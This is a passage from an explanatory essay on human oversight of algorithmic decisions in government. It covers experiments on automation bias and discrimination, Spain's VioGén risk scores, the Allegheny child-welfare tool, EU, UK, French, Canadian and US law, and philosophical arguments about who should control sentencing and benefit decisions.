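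An algorithm may still influence a reviewer who keeps her independence. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions that Green cites, judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score. People often do not notice this shift. A judge could disagree with a score of "high risk" and still spend the hearing thinking about risk, when she might otherwise have asked who would look after the defendant's children.

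### Can reviewers prevent discrimination?

Governments often want human review because they fear that an algorithm will discriminate. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether review prevents this. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were not public officials, but like many officials, they choose between applicants in their work.

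The researchers first had 528 other people play the applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan's proceeds to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would do well. Gender and nationality were among the inputs to the "generic" models but not the "fair" ones. Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, as an employer or a lender, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third saw grades from a fair model and a third saw grades from a generic model. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers also warned the people using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

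The participants who were warned were no less likely to follow the advice than those with a fair model. Neither group followed it closely. Even when the two applicants' grades were far apart, participants chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time. They would have earned more by always following the model.

The advice nevertheless changed who got the jobs and loans. Participants who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared when they had advice from a fair model, and turned into discrimination against women when the advice came from a generic model. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians. So reviewers can reject much of an algorithm's advice and still pass on its bias. The advice has only a small effect on the choice between any two applicants, and a person who looks at 12 pairs cannot see a pattern that appears only over thousands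 of choices.

In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants' stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices to the same extent in all three groups. The models neither strengthened nor weakened the reviewers' prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair models to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic ones more often when these matched their preferences, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support.

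An earlier experiment they cite gives clearer evidence of selective agreement. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. An official with such a prejudice could make things worse by correcting an algorithm's mistakes about some people but not others.

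Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only a few euros at stake, but those who wanted to earn money had some reason to follow the generic models, which were somewhat more accurate than the fair ones. Real jobs bring other pressures. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation. A caseworker whose director has a savings target is in a similar position. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

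### What an override rate can show

Spain offers a rare figure for how often officials overrule an algorithm in practice. When a woman reports violence by a partner, police officers answer a series of yes-or-no questions in a system called VioGén, such as whether the man used a weapon or showed controlling behaviour. The system then computes a score for the risk that he will attack her again. A woman with a high score may get regular patrols by her home and access to a shelter, while one with a low score gets less help. Officers are authorised and trained to change the score if the evidence warrants it, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times investigation that appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). An outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same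 figure.

One of the women was Lobna Hemid. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes the investigation's account of her case. In Madrid in 2022, an officer clicked through 35 questions, VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. Her husband went free after one night in custody, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

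Other women were also killed after receiving low scores. Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women (56%) had scores of negligible or low risk. By comparison, The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that VioGén rated the women as facing little risk in about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases. Women with low scores therefore seem to make up a smaller share of the victims than of the cases, which suggests that the scores carry information. The comparison is rough, since the figures cover different years and the police give more protection to women with high scores.

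The 95% also doesn't show that the officers were careless, because good reviewers would nearly always accept scores that were nearly always right. Imagine a simpler system that labels 1,000 women "safe" or "in danger" and gets 100 of them wrong. Officers change 50 labels, so they accept 95% regardless of which labels they change. If all 50 changes correct a mistake, the number of errors falls from 100 to 50. If the officers pick the 50 labels at random, they will correct about five mistakes and make about 45 new ones, which raises the number of errors to about 140.

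To tell these cases apart, the police would have to compare what happened to the women whose scores officers changed with what happened to similar women whose scores stood. That comparison is difficult because changing a score can affect the outcome. If an officer raises a woman's score, patrols start passing her house. If she then comes to no harm, she may have been safe all along, or the patrols may have protected her. A very high acceptance rate is still a good reason for suspicion, especially in a system where 14% of the women rated at low risk later reported further harm. Spain has since overhauled VioGén, so these figures describe the earlier version.

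### Green's survey of oversight policies

Many governments have written human review into their rules despite these problems. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about controversial risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green found them by searching for recent laws and following up the literature, so the numbers describe only this collection, not legislation worldwide. He sorted the documents by what they demand.

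| Demand | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | A token human role is enough to escape the limits |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | People tend to depart from the algorithm's advice in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it, and what it seems to require rarely improves decisions |

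The third group of policies comes closest to meaningful human control. They do not define the term, but Green draws three requirements from them: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. Green finds that people mostly cannot do what the policies require.

People who can overrule an algorithm often judge badly when to do so. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently reject a risk tool's recommendation to release defendants before trial, which raises the number of people in jail. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Understanding the algorithm does not solve the problem. Green cites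 experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and others in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its errors.

Green's second finding is that requiring oversight lends legitimacy to flawed systems. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court knew the tool might be wrong or biased, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with this. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

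The promise of review also lets those in charge take credit for an algorithm and blame someone else for its failures. Austria's employment service has praised the precision of a program that helps decide what support job seekers get, but calls it only a "second opinion" when people object to it. In Detroit, the police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" work by the investigators and insisted that facial recognition had not failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did do poor work, but they hadn't chosen to buy a system with that record, and Green argues that more of the responsibility lies with the chief and the suppliers. The case resembles the responsibility gap, except that here someone did get blamed, and it was the investigators, who had the least power over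 the system.

Experiments and field data support Green's finding that people oversee algorithms badly, but the finding about legitimacy rests on examples of how courts, agencies and companies defend their systems. Measuring that effect would require knowing which systems authorities would have given up if they could not have promised human review. The promise could nevertheless do harm. Several pieces of official guidance treat a decision as automated if the official agrees with the algorithm too often, which gives authorities an incentive to have officials overrule some outputs, whether or not those outputs are wrong. If an authority trusts an algorithm only when staff regularly override it, Green recommends improving the algorithm or stopping its use.

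### Reviewers who did catch errors

The best evidence on the other side comes from an accident at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, which a model computes from administrative records to indicate the risk to the children. If a child scores 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into the model, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and examined how workers had handled 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, before and after the county introduced the tool.

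The workers took the scores into account. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the change, but afterwards it chose more reports with high scores. It investigated 71% of the families whose corrected scores put them in the top group, up from 58% before the change.

The workers also did not follow the scores blindly. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of those whose score was lower than the correct one for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. They could not see the correct score, so they must have noticed something in the call or the records. Their suspicions also tended to be right. After investigators visited, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but to only 15% of the others in that range.

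The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. When a fault put a family into the group that needs a supervisor's approval, the workers still sent it for investigation 57% of the time, compared with 66% for the group as a whole. This matters because a needless investigation is serious for a family. The study also defines an error as a difference between the score shown and the score the model would have given with the right inputs. If the model itself treated parents unfairly, for example by counting their past use of public services against them, the study could not show whether the workers noticed.

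Green mentions this study briefly and contrasts it with research in which wrong outputs made experts' judgements worse. The study does not outweigh that larger body of research, and most of the scores in Allegheny were close to correct. But it does show that trained people can catch some serious errors in real cases, so it is worth asking what helped them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions one by one, so they can only suggest likely causes. The workers heard the call themselves, and they had the access and time to check the administrative records that the model drew on, which still held the correct values. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read a file without it. Workers who joined later may lack that skill, and the researchers recommend finding out whether they need special training. The workers were also free to disagree with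 the score, though they sometimes had to ask a supervisor.

The tool did not explain its scores, and this may have helped. If the screen had listed the values behind each score, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and not opened the records. Giving caseworkers a language model's summary of each file creates a similar problem. The summary would save time, but a caseworker who read it instead of the file would lose the independent source that the Allegheny workers relied on. A fact the model overlooked would be missing from both its summary and its recommendation. It would be sensible to measure how well caseworkers detect such omissions before making them responsible for detecting them.

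Managers, not the reviewer, control these conditions. They decide how many cases she gets, which records she may open and whether she suffers for disagreeing with the algorithm too often. She can have real control over single cases, but only if they arrange her work to allow it.

### Testing review before relying on it

Green proposes that authorities be required to prove that such arrangements work. At present, a rule that requires a human in the loop lets an authority use almost any algorithm as long as someone reviews the results. Under Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, an authority has to pass two stages before it can use an algorithm for important decisions.

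In the first stage, the authority writes a report to justify the algorithm. The report first addresses whether anyone should use an algorithm for this purpose. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, because he thinks they would be unjust even if the technology made no mistakes. For other uses, the authority has to consider how much the decision depends on judging individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has done well in rigorous and open tests, the authority can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human interference may make the results worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

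The authority must then test the people and the algorithm together, because people can make bad decisions even with an accurate model. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal obvious problems, and then testing the officials who will do the job. A benefit office could give caseworkers old files with known outcomes, plant wrong scores in some of them, and count how many mistakes the caseworkers correct and how many they add. This would recreate the error in Allegheny without risk to any family. The office could also compare ways of working. Green cites evidence that people do better if they reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice.

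In the second stage, the authority publishes the report, which the public or a democratically accountable body, such as a city council, must review and approve before the authority may use the algorithm. The authority's leaders would then have publicly stated that their staff can oversee the system, so they would find it harder to blame the caseworker if it later harmed someone.

Under the proposal, the authority that wants the algorithm also writes the report, and an office that has spent two years on a project will be reluctant to conclude that its staff can't oversee it. Public review is meant to guard against this, but a council can only question the results if it understands how the office tested the system. Laboratory tests may also mislead, because caseworkers who know that some of the scores are wrong will check more carefully than they would on a normal day with 80 claims waiting.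 De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn that people may treat a hypothetical case of child abuse differently from a real one.

A good test result can also go out of date. The staff who passed may leave, and those who stay may get used to the score and stop opening the files. Green therefore wants authorities to keep monitoring how officials use the algorithm, including whether they override it more often for one racial group than for another. An office could add a few test files with planted errors to the normal queue every month. If caseworkers began to miss the errors, the office would have to give them more time or training, or stop describing their review as a safeguard.

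## What control does the law require of an authority?

Suppose a mother applies for child benefit. A model gives her claim a fraud score of 82 out of 100, and a caseworker with 80 files to clear that day glances at the claim, agrees with the score and signs the refusal. The mother can appeal, as with any refusal. Whether the benefit office owes her anything more because it used a model depends on the country, and often on how much legal weight the caseworker's signature has.

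### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union restricts automated decisions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law since 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes an earlier restriction, a French act of 1978 that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. An EU directive of 1995 turned this into a general right.

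Article 22 applies when three things are true:

- there is a decision about a person;
- it rests solely on automated processing;
- it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The article is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union read it as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A benefit office can therefore break the law even if the mother never invokes her right.

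The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises it. A benefit office does not pay benefits under a contract, and someone who needs the money for food can hardly consent freely, so the office will normally need a law. The preamble to the GDPR mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which legislators may authorise automated decisions. According to the Court, such a law must oblige the office to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. It must also let the person obtain human intervention, put her point of view and challenge the decision. The human who intervenes reviews the decision after it has been made, and may have the same score on the screen and the same queue of files.

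In the mother's case a human did sign. If any signature counted, an office could escape the prohibition by paying someone to click "confirm", so the European data protection regulators said in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review". In a March 2025 draft, the Dutch regulator argued that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must do so when the case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Its final guidance also requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

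In August 2026 the same regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 because software had deactivated drivers' accounts with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that had received the drivers' complaint. Uber has appealed. Because the regulator found no review at all, the fine does not show how much review would have been enough. An earlier case did involve human reviews by Uber, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

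Under this approach, a regulator could well treat the decision to refuse the mother as automated, because the caseworker considered only the score, even though she was free to disagree with it. The GDPR also helps the mother by requiring the office to be able to show that it processes data lawfully. That will be difficult if the office keeps no record of what its reviewers looked at.

### When the score is the decision

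*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA ruling, after a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it, SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

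The Court held that the score could itself be the decision. In the GDPR, "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If the lender "draws strongly" on the score, Article 22 applies to the agency that produces it. The Court was also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it.

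If a private firm or another public body computes the mother's score and the benefit office nearly always follows it, her case is almost the same as the loan case. If the office runs its own model, only part of the Court's reasoning applies. The score still determines the outcome, but the office that issues the refusal also holds the information about the model, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. The Court limited its answer to circumstances like those before it, and a national court could reasonably decide the mother's case either way.

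The test depends on how often the outcome follows the score. A high rate of agreement, as with Spain's VioGén, can result from careless reviewers or from good scores, and the ruling does not distinguish between the two. Treating them alike is defensible, since in both cases the score determines what happens to nearly everyone, but it adds to an office's incentive to overrule scores for show.

If Article 22 applies, the mother can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a further ruling in February 2025, which Rijo summarises, the Court of Justice held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organisation that claims trade secrecy must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides what to release.

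In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that an organisation may fully automate a decision even where a human could have made it. For now the existing article remains in force.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system instead of the single decision, so the caseworker's signature does not take the case outside it. Under Annex III, systems count as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission gives examples of tools that do not count as high-risk, such as a program that only works out which official should assess an application. Once staff refuse claims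 because of the model's score, the benefit office can no longer argue that its model is a similar tool that only sorts claims for checking. A program whose rules people wrote entirely by hand is not an AI system under the Act, however much harm it does, but the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt the police and border agencies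 from it.

Most of these duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops the system, which must either build the means of oversight into the product or identify measures for the authority to take. Article 26 requires the authority to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A 2025 legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, finds that the focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. In the mother's case, the software firm can put a warning about automation bias on the caseworker's screen, but it has no control over her workload of 80 files, and people who have been warned still tend to follow the machine. Article 14 also requires only that she can override the score, so an office could satisfy its wording without ever measuring whether its staff notice wrong scores.

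None of this binds the benefit office yet. Article 14 was due to apply to systems like this one from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the date to 2 December 2027. Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that will check compliance. For a system already in use on 2 December 2027, the duties normally begin only if someone significantly changes its design. Public authorities, however, must bring their existing systems into line by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An office that starts using its model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply with Article 14.

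The Act also contains a right that fits the mother's case better than Article 22 does. Under Article 86, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person can ask for a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision. The decision need only be "on the basis of" the system's output, so the right applies even if a human signed the decision. It is doubtful whether she can use this right yet. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the parts with a later date. However, the article that classifies systems as high-risk does have a later date, and until it applies, the office can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

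### The United Kingdom and the duty to inquire

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These generally allow significant automated decisions if the organisation offers safeguards, but keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards, set out in Article 22C, give people the right to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

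These rights belong only to people whose case had no meaningful human involvement. If the caseworker's five minutes count as meaningful, the mother has none of them, even if the score persuaded the caseworker. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule of public law can fill this gap.

An authority must ask itself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this test in the House of Lords in 1976, in a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, but after a local election the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had to choose pupils for them before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to help. The Education Secretary thought the council was being unreasonable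 and ordered it to carry out the old plan. He failed the test because, although he knew about the teachers' threat, he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

The caseworker is in a similar position if she knows the score but not how reliable it is. Huq argues that when an authority relies substantially on an AI recommendation, it has to inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case, including whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far the inquiry must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the output. Suppose the benefit office has never checked how many claims with scores above 80 turn out to be false, or it tested the model only on people with one steady job, while the mother has three casual ones. In either case, it refused her money without information it plainly needed. Huq's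 argument would give legal force to something close to the tracing condition, since someone at the authority would have to understand the tool.

The duty is limited, however, because it is mainly the authority that decides what to look into, as the High Court explained in a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. Skipping a sensible inquiry is not in itself a breach. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on the system being reliable.

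Huq is probably right that a case as stark as the mother's needs no new standard. A score is weak evidence that a particular person hid income, and an office that cannot say how often its scores are wrong has little other evidence. Craig's worry has more force in less extreme cases. An office that once commissioned a short test, but never looked at the results for casual workers, might well persuade a court that it had done enough. The mother must also find out that a model scored her before she can bring such a claim, and the caseworker's signature removed safeguards in Article 22C that included the right to be told.

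Huq builds on cases about schools, a king's remains and immigration decisions. None of them concerned algorithms, so a future court would have to decide whether the duty extends this far.

### France: an authority must master its algorithm

The French Constitutional Council also addressed what an authority must understand, but in reviewing whether a law was constitutional. In 2018 the French parliament adapted the country's data protection law to the GDPR. It used the GDPR's exception for decisions that national law authorises to let public bodies take individual decisions solely by algorithm. Senators challenged the law before the Council, which upheld it on several conditions in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018.

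The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm, and must explain the main features of how it works to anyone who asks. If the authority cannot explain them without revealing something that the law keeps secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone. People must be able to appeal within the administration, and the official who hears the appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm again. The algorithm may not use sensitive data.

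The Council also required the authority to master the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to her. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval may therefore not be the sole basis of an individual decision.

An office can still use machine learning under this rule. Engineers can train a fraud model on old claims, test it and then freeze it, so that it does not revise its rules while in use, and the office can approve each new version before staff start to use it. The duty to explain is harder to meet. Robbins would allow an office to use a model without knowing how it arrives at each output, if the office keeps it within a tight envelope. The Council's standard is stricter, because the mother is entitled to learn how the algorithm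 treated *her*, and a description of its training data and limits would not explain that. It may be impossible to give an account that is both detailed and intelligible of a model that adds up hundreds of small influences. The office would then have to choose a simpler model or let people decide.

But the strictest parts of the decision concern algorithms that decide alone. If a French caseworker really reviewed the claim, the ban on self-revising algorithms would not apply, and neither would the rule against algorithms whose workings must be kept secret. The mother would still have a right to know that an algorithm contributed to the refusal, and to ask how much it contributed, which data it used and how it weighted them. The office could refuse to answer if French law protects the information, as it does for some information about how authorities detect offences. An office is likely to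 claim that exception for a fraud model.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2019, applies whether a system assists an official's judgement or replaces it. Before a department uses such a system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels according to how serious and lasting its effects may be. The system may decide by itself at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two upper levels.

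A Canadian official would have to judge how badly a wrong refusal could hurt a family like the mother's. If the department expects to correct mistakes within weeks, it may place the system on the second level and do without the caseworker. If it recognises that a family could lose its home in the meantime, a higher level is more appropriate. At either level, the department must test the data for bias, tell applicants about the system, give the mother a meaningful explanation of the refusal, tell her how to challenge it, and publish the assessment. The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, which can amend it without a vote in parliament and has done so several times. It does not apply to the provinces, which run much of Canadian welfare, or to national security systems.

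In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which directs federal agencies on the President's behalf, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memorandum, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. The rules therefore apply even if a human makes the final decision. Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to these systems or stop using them. They must test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who work with it, arrange suitable human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and seek feedback from users and the public. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

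Under the new memorandum, a federal agency that refused the mother's claim mainly because of the score would have to give her access to human review where appropriate. The memorandum it replaced, issued a year earlier by the Biden administration, also told agencies to notify people harmed by a decision that AI had influenced. The new list has no separate item for this. The new memorandum also would not help someone whose benefits come from a state government, as many American benefits do.

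### Who decides whether the system exists?

All these rules can help the mother, at least under some interpretations of what the caseworker did. They are much less help to citizens who think the benefit office should not score families at all.

| Rule | Does it cover the refusal that the caseworker signed? | What say does the public have over the system? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | If her review was a token one, and perhaps if the score was decisive | Parliament must usually authorise automated decisions on benefits |
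| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027, or by August 2030 for existing systems | None |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Only if her review was not meaningful | None |
| *Tameside* duty | Yes, if courts accept Huq's argument | None |
| French decision 2018-765 DC | Only in part if she really reviewed the claim | Parliament authorised such decisions in general |
| Canadian directive | Yes | People can read the impact assessment |
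| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, if the score was a principal basis | Agencies seek feedback |

The European Commission's *Recital 96* explains that, under the AI Act, public bodies should also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. But the authority that wants the system carries out the assessment, and it needs no vote of approval. The Canadian assessments are at least public, so a journalist or an opposition politician can use them to start an argument. American agencies have to listen to the public but may go ahead even if people object.

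Only the GDPR's requirement for a law gives elected representatives the power to refuse, and they can give up that power in a single vote. The French parliament authorised public bodies in general to make decisions by algorithm, subject to conditions, and let them choose the systems. It did not individually examine systems such as a fraud model, a tax model or a school admissions program.

Even that vote is unnecessary if an official's review of the cases an algorithm selects counts as meaningful. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that authorities may in that case use automated risk selection without specific legislation. They must investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. They still need a legal basis for handling the data, but a statute that gives a benefit office the task of paying child benefit may be enough, even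 if nobody in parliament had a scoring model in mind.

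## Who must hold the control?

Someone decides how a benefit office's scoring model works, even if parliament has never heard of the model. That person may be an engineer at a software firm, a manager at the office, or a caseworker who has learned which scores to ignore. In 2023 Robbins compared four candidates for control over an AI system, each of whom can control something the others can't: the designer, the official who operates it, the person subject to it, and the government.

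### Four candidates

Designers act first, and they can turn a project down. When Google joined Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to put AI to military use, some of its engineers tried to make the company pull out. A soldier who objects to a finished system can refuse to operate it, but she can't stop another soldier from operating it. Designers also choose the training data. One program for detecting skin cancer learned from 2,436 images for which the patient's skin colour was known, and only ten showed darker skin. A doctor who knows this can give the program's answer less weight when her patient has dark skin, but she can't repair the program.

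The designer's control mostly ends when the system is delivered. An engineer may build a fraud model to choose claims for a check, but the office may then use its scores to stop payments. After delivery, the official decides what happens to each claim, as far as her time, training and information allow.

People subject to a system have an easily overlooked kind of control. They can adjust their own conduct if they know how the system will respond to it. When Robbins cycles through a city, he looks drivers in the eye to make sure they have seen him, and changes course if they haven't. He can't do this with a self-driving car. But a mother who knows that irregular wages raise her fraud score can enclose a letter from each employer. This control can become a burden, as when researchers at Princeton built a device for pedestrians to wear so that driverless cars would recognise them. Cheats can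 also look honest by using what they know about the system, so an office has some reason to withhold that information.

Governments can decide which purposes are acceptable, as the EU's AI Act does by banning some uses. But they can't watch every system at work, and they can lose control by delegating too much of it. Robbins gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max. The American authorities let Boeing do much of the work of certifying its own aircraft, although the company had a strong incentive to approve it, and hundreds of people died.

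| Candidate | Can control | Cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Whether to build the system, its method and its training data | What a customer does with it later |
| Official | Whether to act on an output in a given case | The data, the settings and her own workload |
| Person subject to it | Her own conduct towards the system, if she knows how it works | Whether anyone assesses her |
| Government | Permitted purposes and the duties of everyone else | The daily operation of each system |

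Robbins is writing about AI in general, where the government regulates other people's machines. When a benefit office uses a model, the government is also the customer. A transport ministry has no stake in a car maker's profits, but a minister who needs savings may want both a harsh fraud model and lenient rules for it. Citizens appear on the list only as people subject to a system. The mother also has a vote, and she would have it even if no model ever scored her. Robbins shows what each candidate can do, but we need a further argument to show which has the right to decide.

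### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

The philosopher Isaac Taylor made such an argument in 2023 about criminal sentencing. He imagines two judges. Judge Judy considers all the relevant factors and decides the sentence herself. Judge Joe always imposes the sentence recommended by a program called ProTRACTOR, which is exactly as good as Judy at finding the right sentence.

No current tool comes close to this. COMPAS, for example, uses the answers to 137 questions to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending on a ten-point scale, which doesn't measure how serious the crime was. Taylor deliberately gives Joe a much better program, so that if something is still missing from his courtroom, better technology won't supply it.

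Taylor thinks that condemnation is missing. He draws on Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1965 that punishment expresses a community's disapproval of a crime. A state that leaves a terrible crime unpunished seems to condone it, and its victims may conclude that their community does not take them seriously. The amount of punishment also shows the criminal, in Robert Nozick's words, that "this is how wrong what you did was". Taylor argues that sentencing can express degrees of disapproval in the same way. A judge who gives a burglar nearly the maximum sentence because he acted without remorse is expressing the view that his crime was worse than that of a burglar who got half as long. This requires somebody who is in a position to condemn, and other people who can see it happen.

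Joe announces his sentences in open court, but Taylor denies that Joe condemns anybody. Taylor bases this on a distinction between two kinds of responsibility. One concerns whether others may praise or blame a person for an act. The other, attributability, concerns whether the act is really that person's own, so that it reflects her values and it makes sense to ask her why she did it.

Taylor argues that the individual sentences are not attributable to Joe. His argument does not depend on whether Joe is to blame when a generally reliable program gets a sentence wrong, which he accepts is disputed. If ProTRACTOR has a racial bias that nobody could have found beforehand, and Joe has none, the biased sentences do not reflect Joe's values. Joe can explain why he relies on the program, but not why this burglar got four years and the last one got three. Although Joe could overrule the program at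 any time, Taylor holds that controlling a sentence takes both the power and the willingness to decide it, and Joe has only the power.

### Judges, humans or public agents?

The obvious remedy is to make Joe decide, but Taylor considers the principle behind it too narrow. That principle, which Taylor calls meaningful judicial control, requires judges to have meaningful control over sentencing decisions. They could still read the program's recommendation, as long as they understood it and formed their own view. Automation bias makes the principle hard to satisfy in practice, and it overlooks the possibility that people other than the judge may do the condemning. People who program a tool to give a racist killer a far longer sentence than a cigarette thief have made a judgement about the two crimes, and the public can tell this from the sentences without reading any code.

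A wider principle, meaningful human control, would let any human hold the control, including a programmer. Taylor thinks this is too wide, because a software company's staff could satisfy it by deciding how bad each crime is. They can condemn burglary as private individuals, but not on behalf of the country. A victim needs society to recognise the wrong, and a society does that through its political institutions, by giving someone the standing to speak for it.

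Taylor therefore settles on a third principle, that public agents must have meaningful control over sentencing decisions. A public agent is someone with standing to act in the name of the political community. Judges qualify, and so could the staff of a public body that designs a sentencing program.

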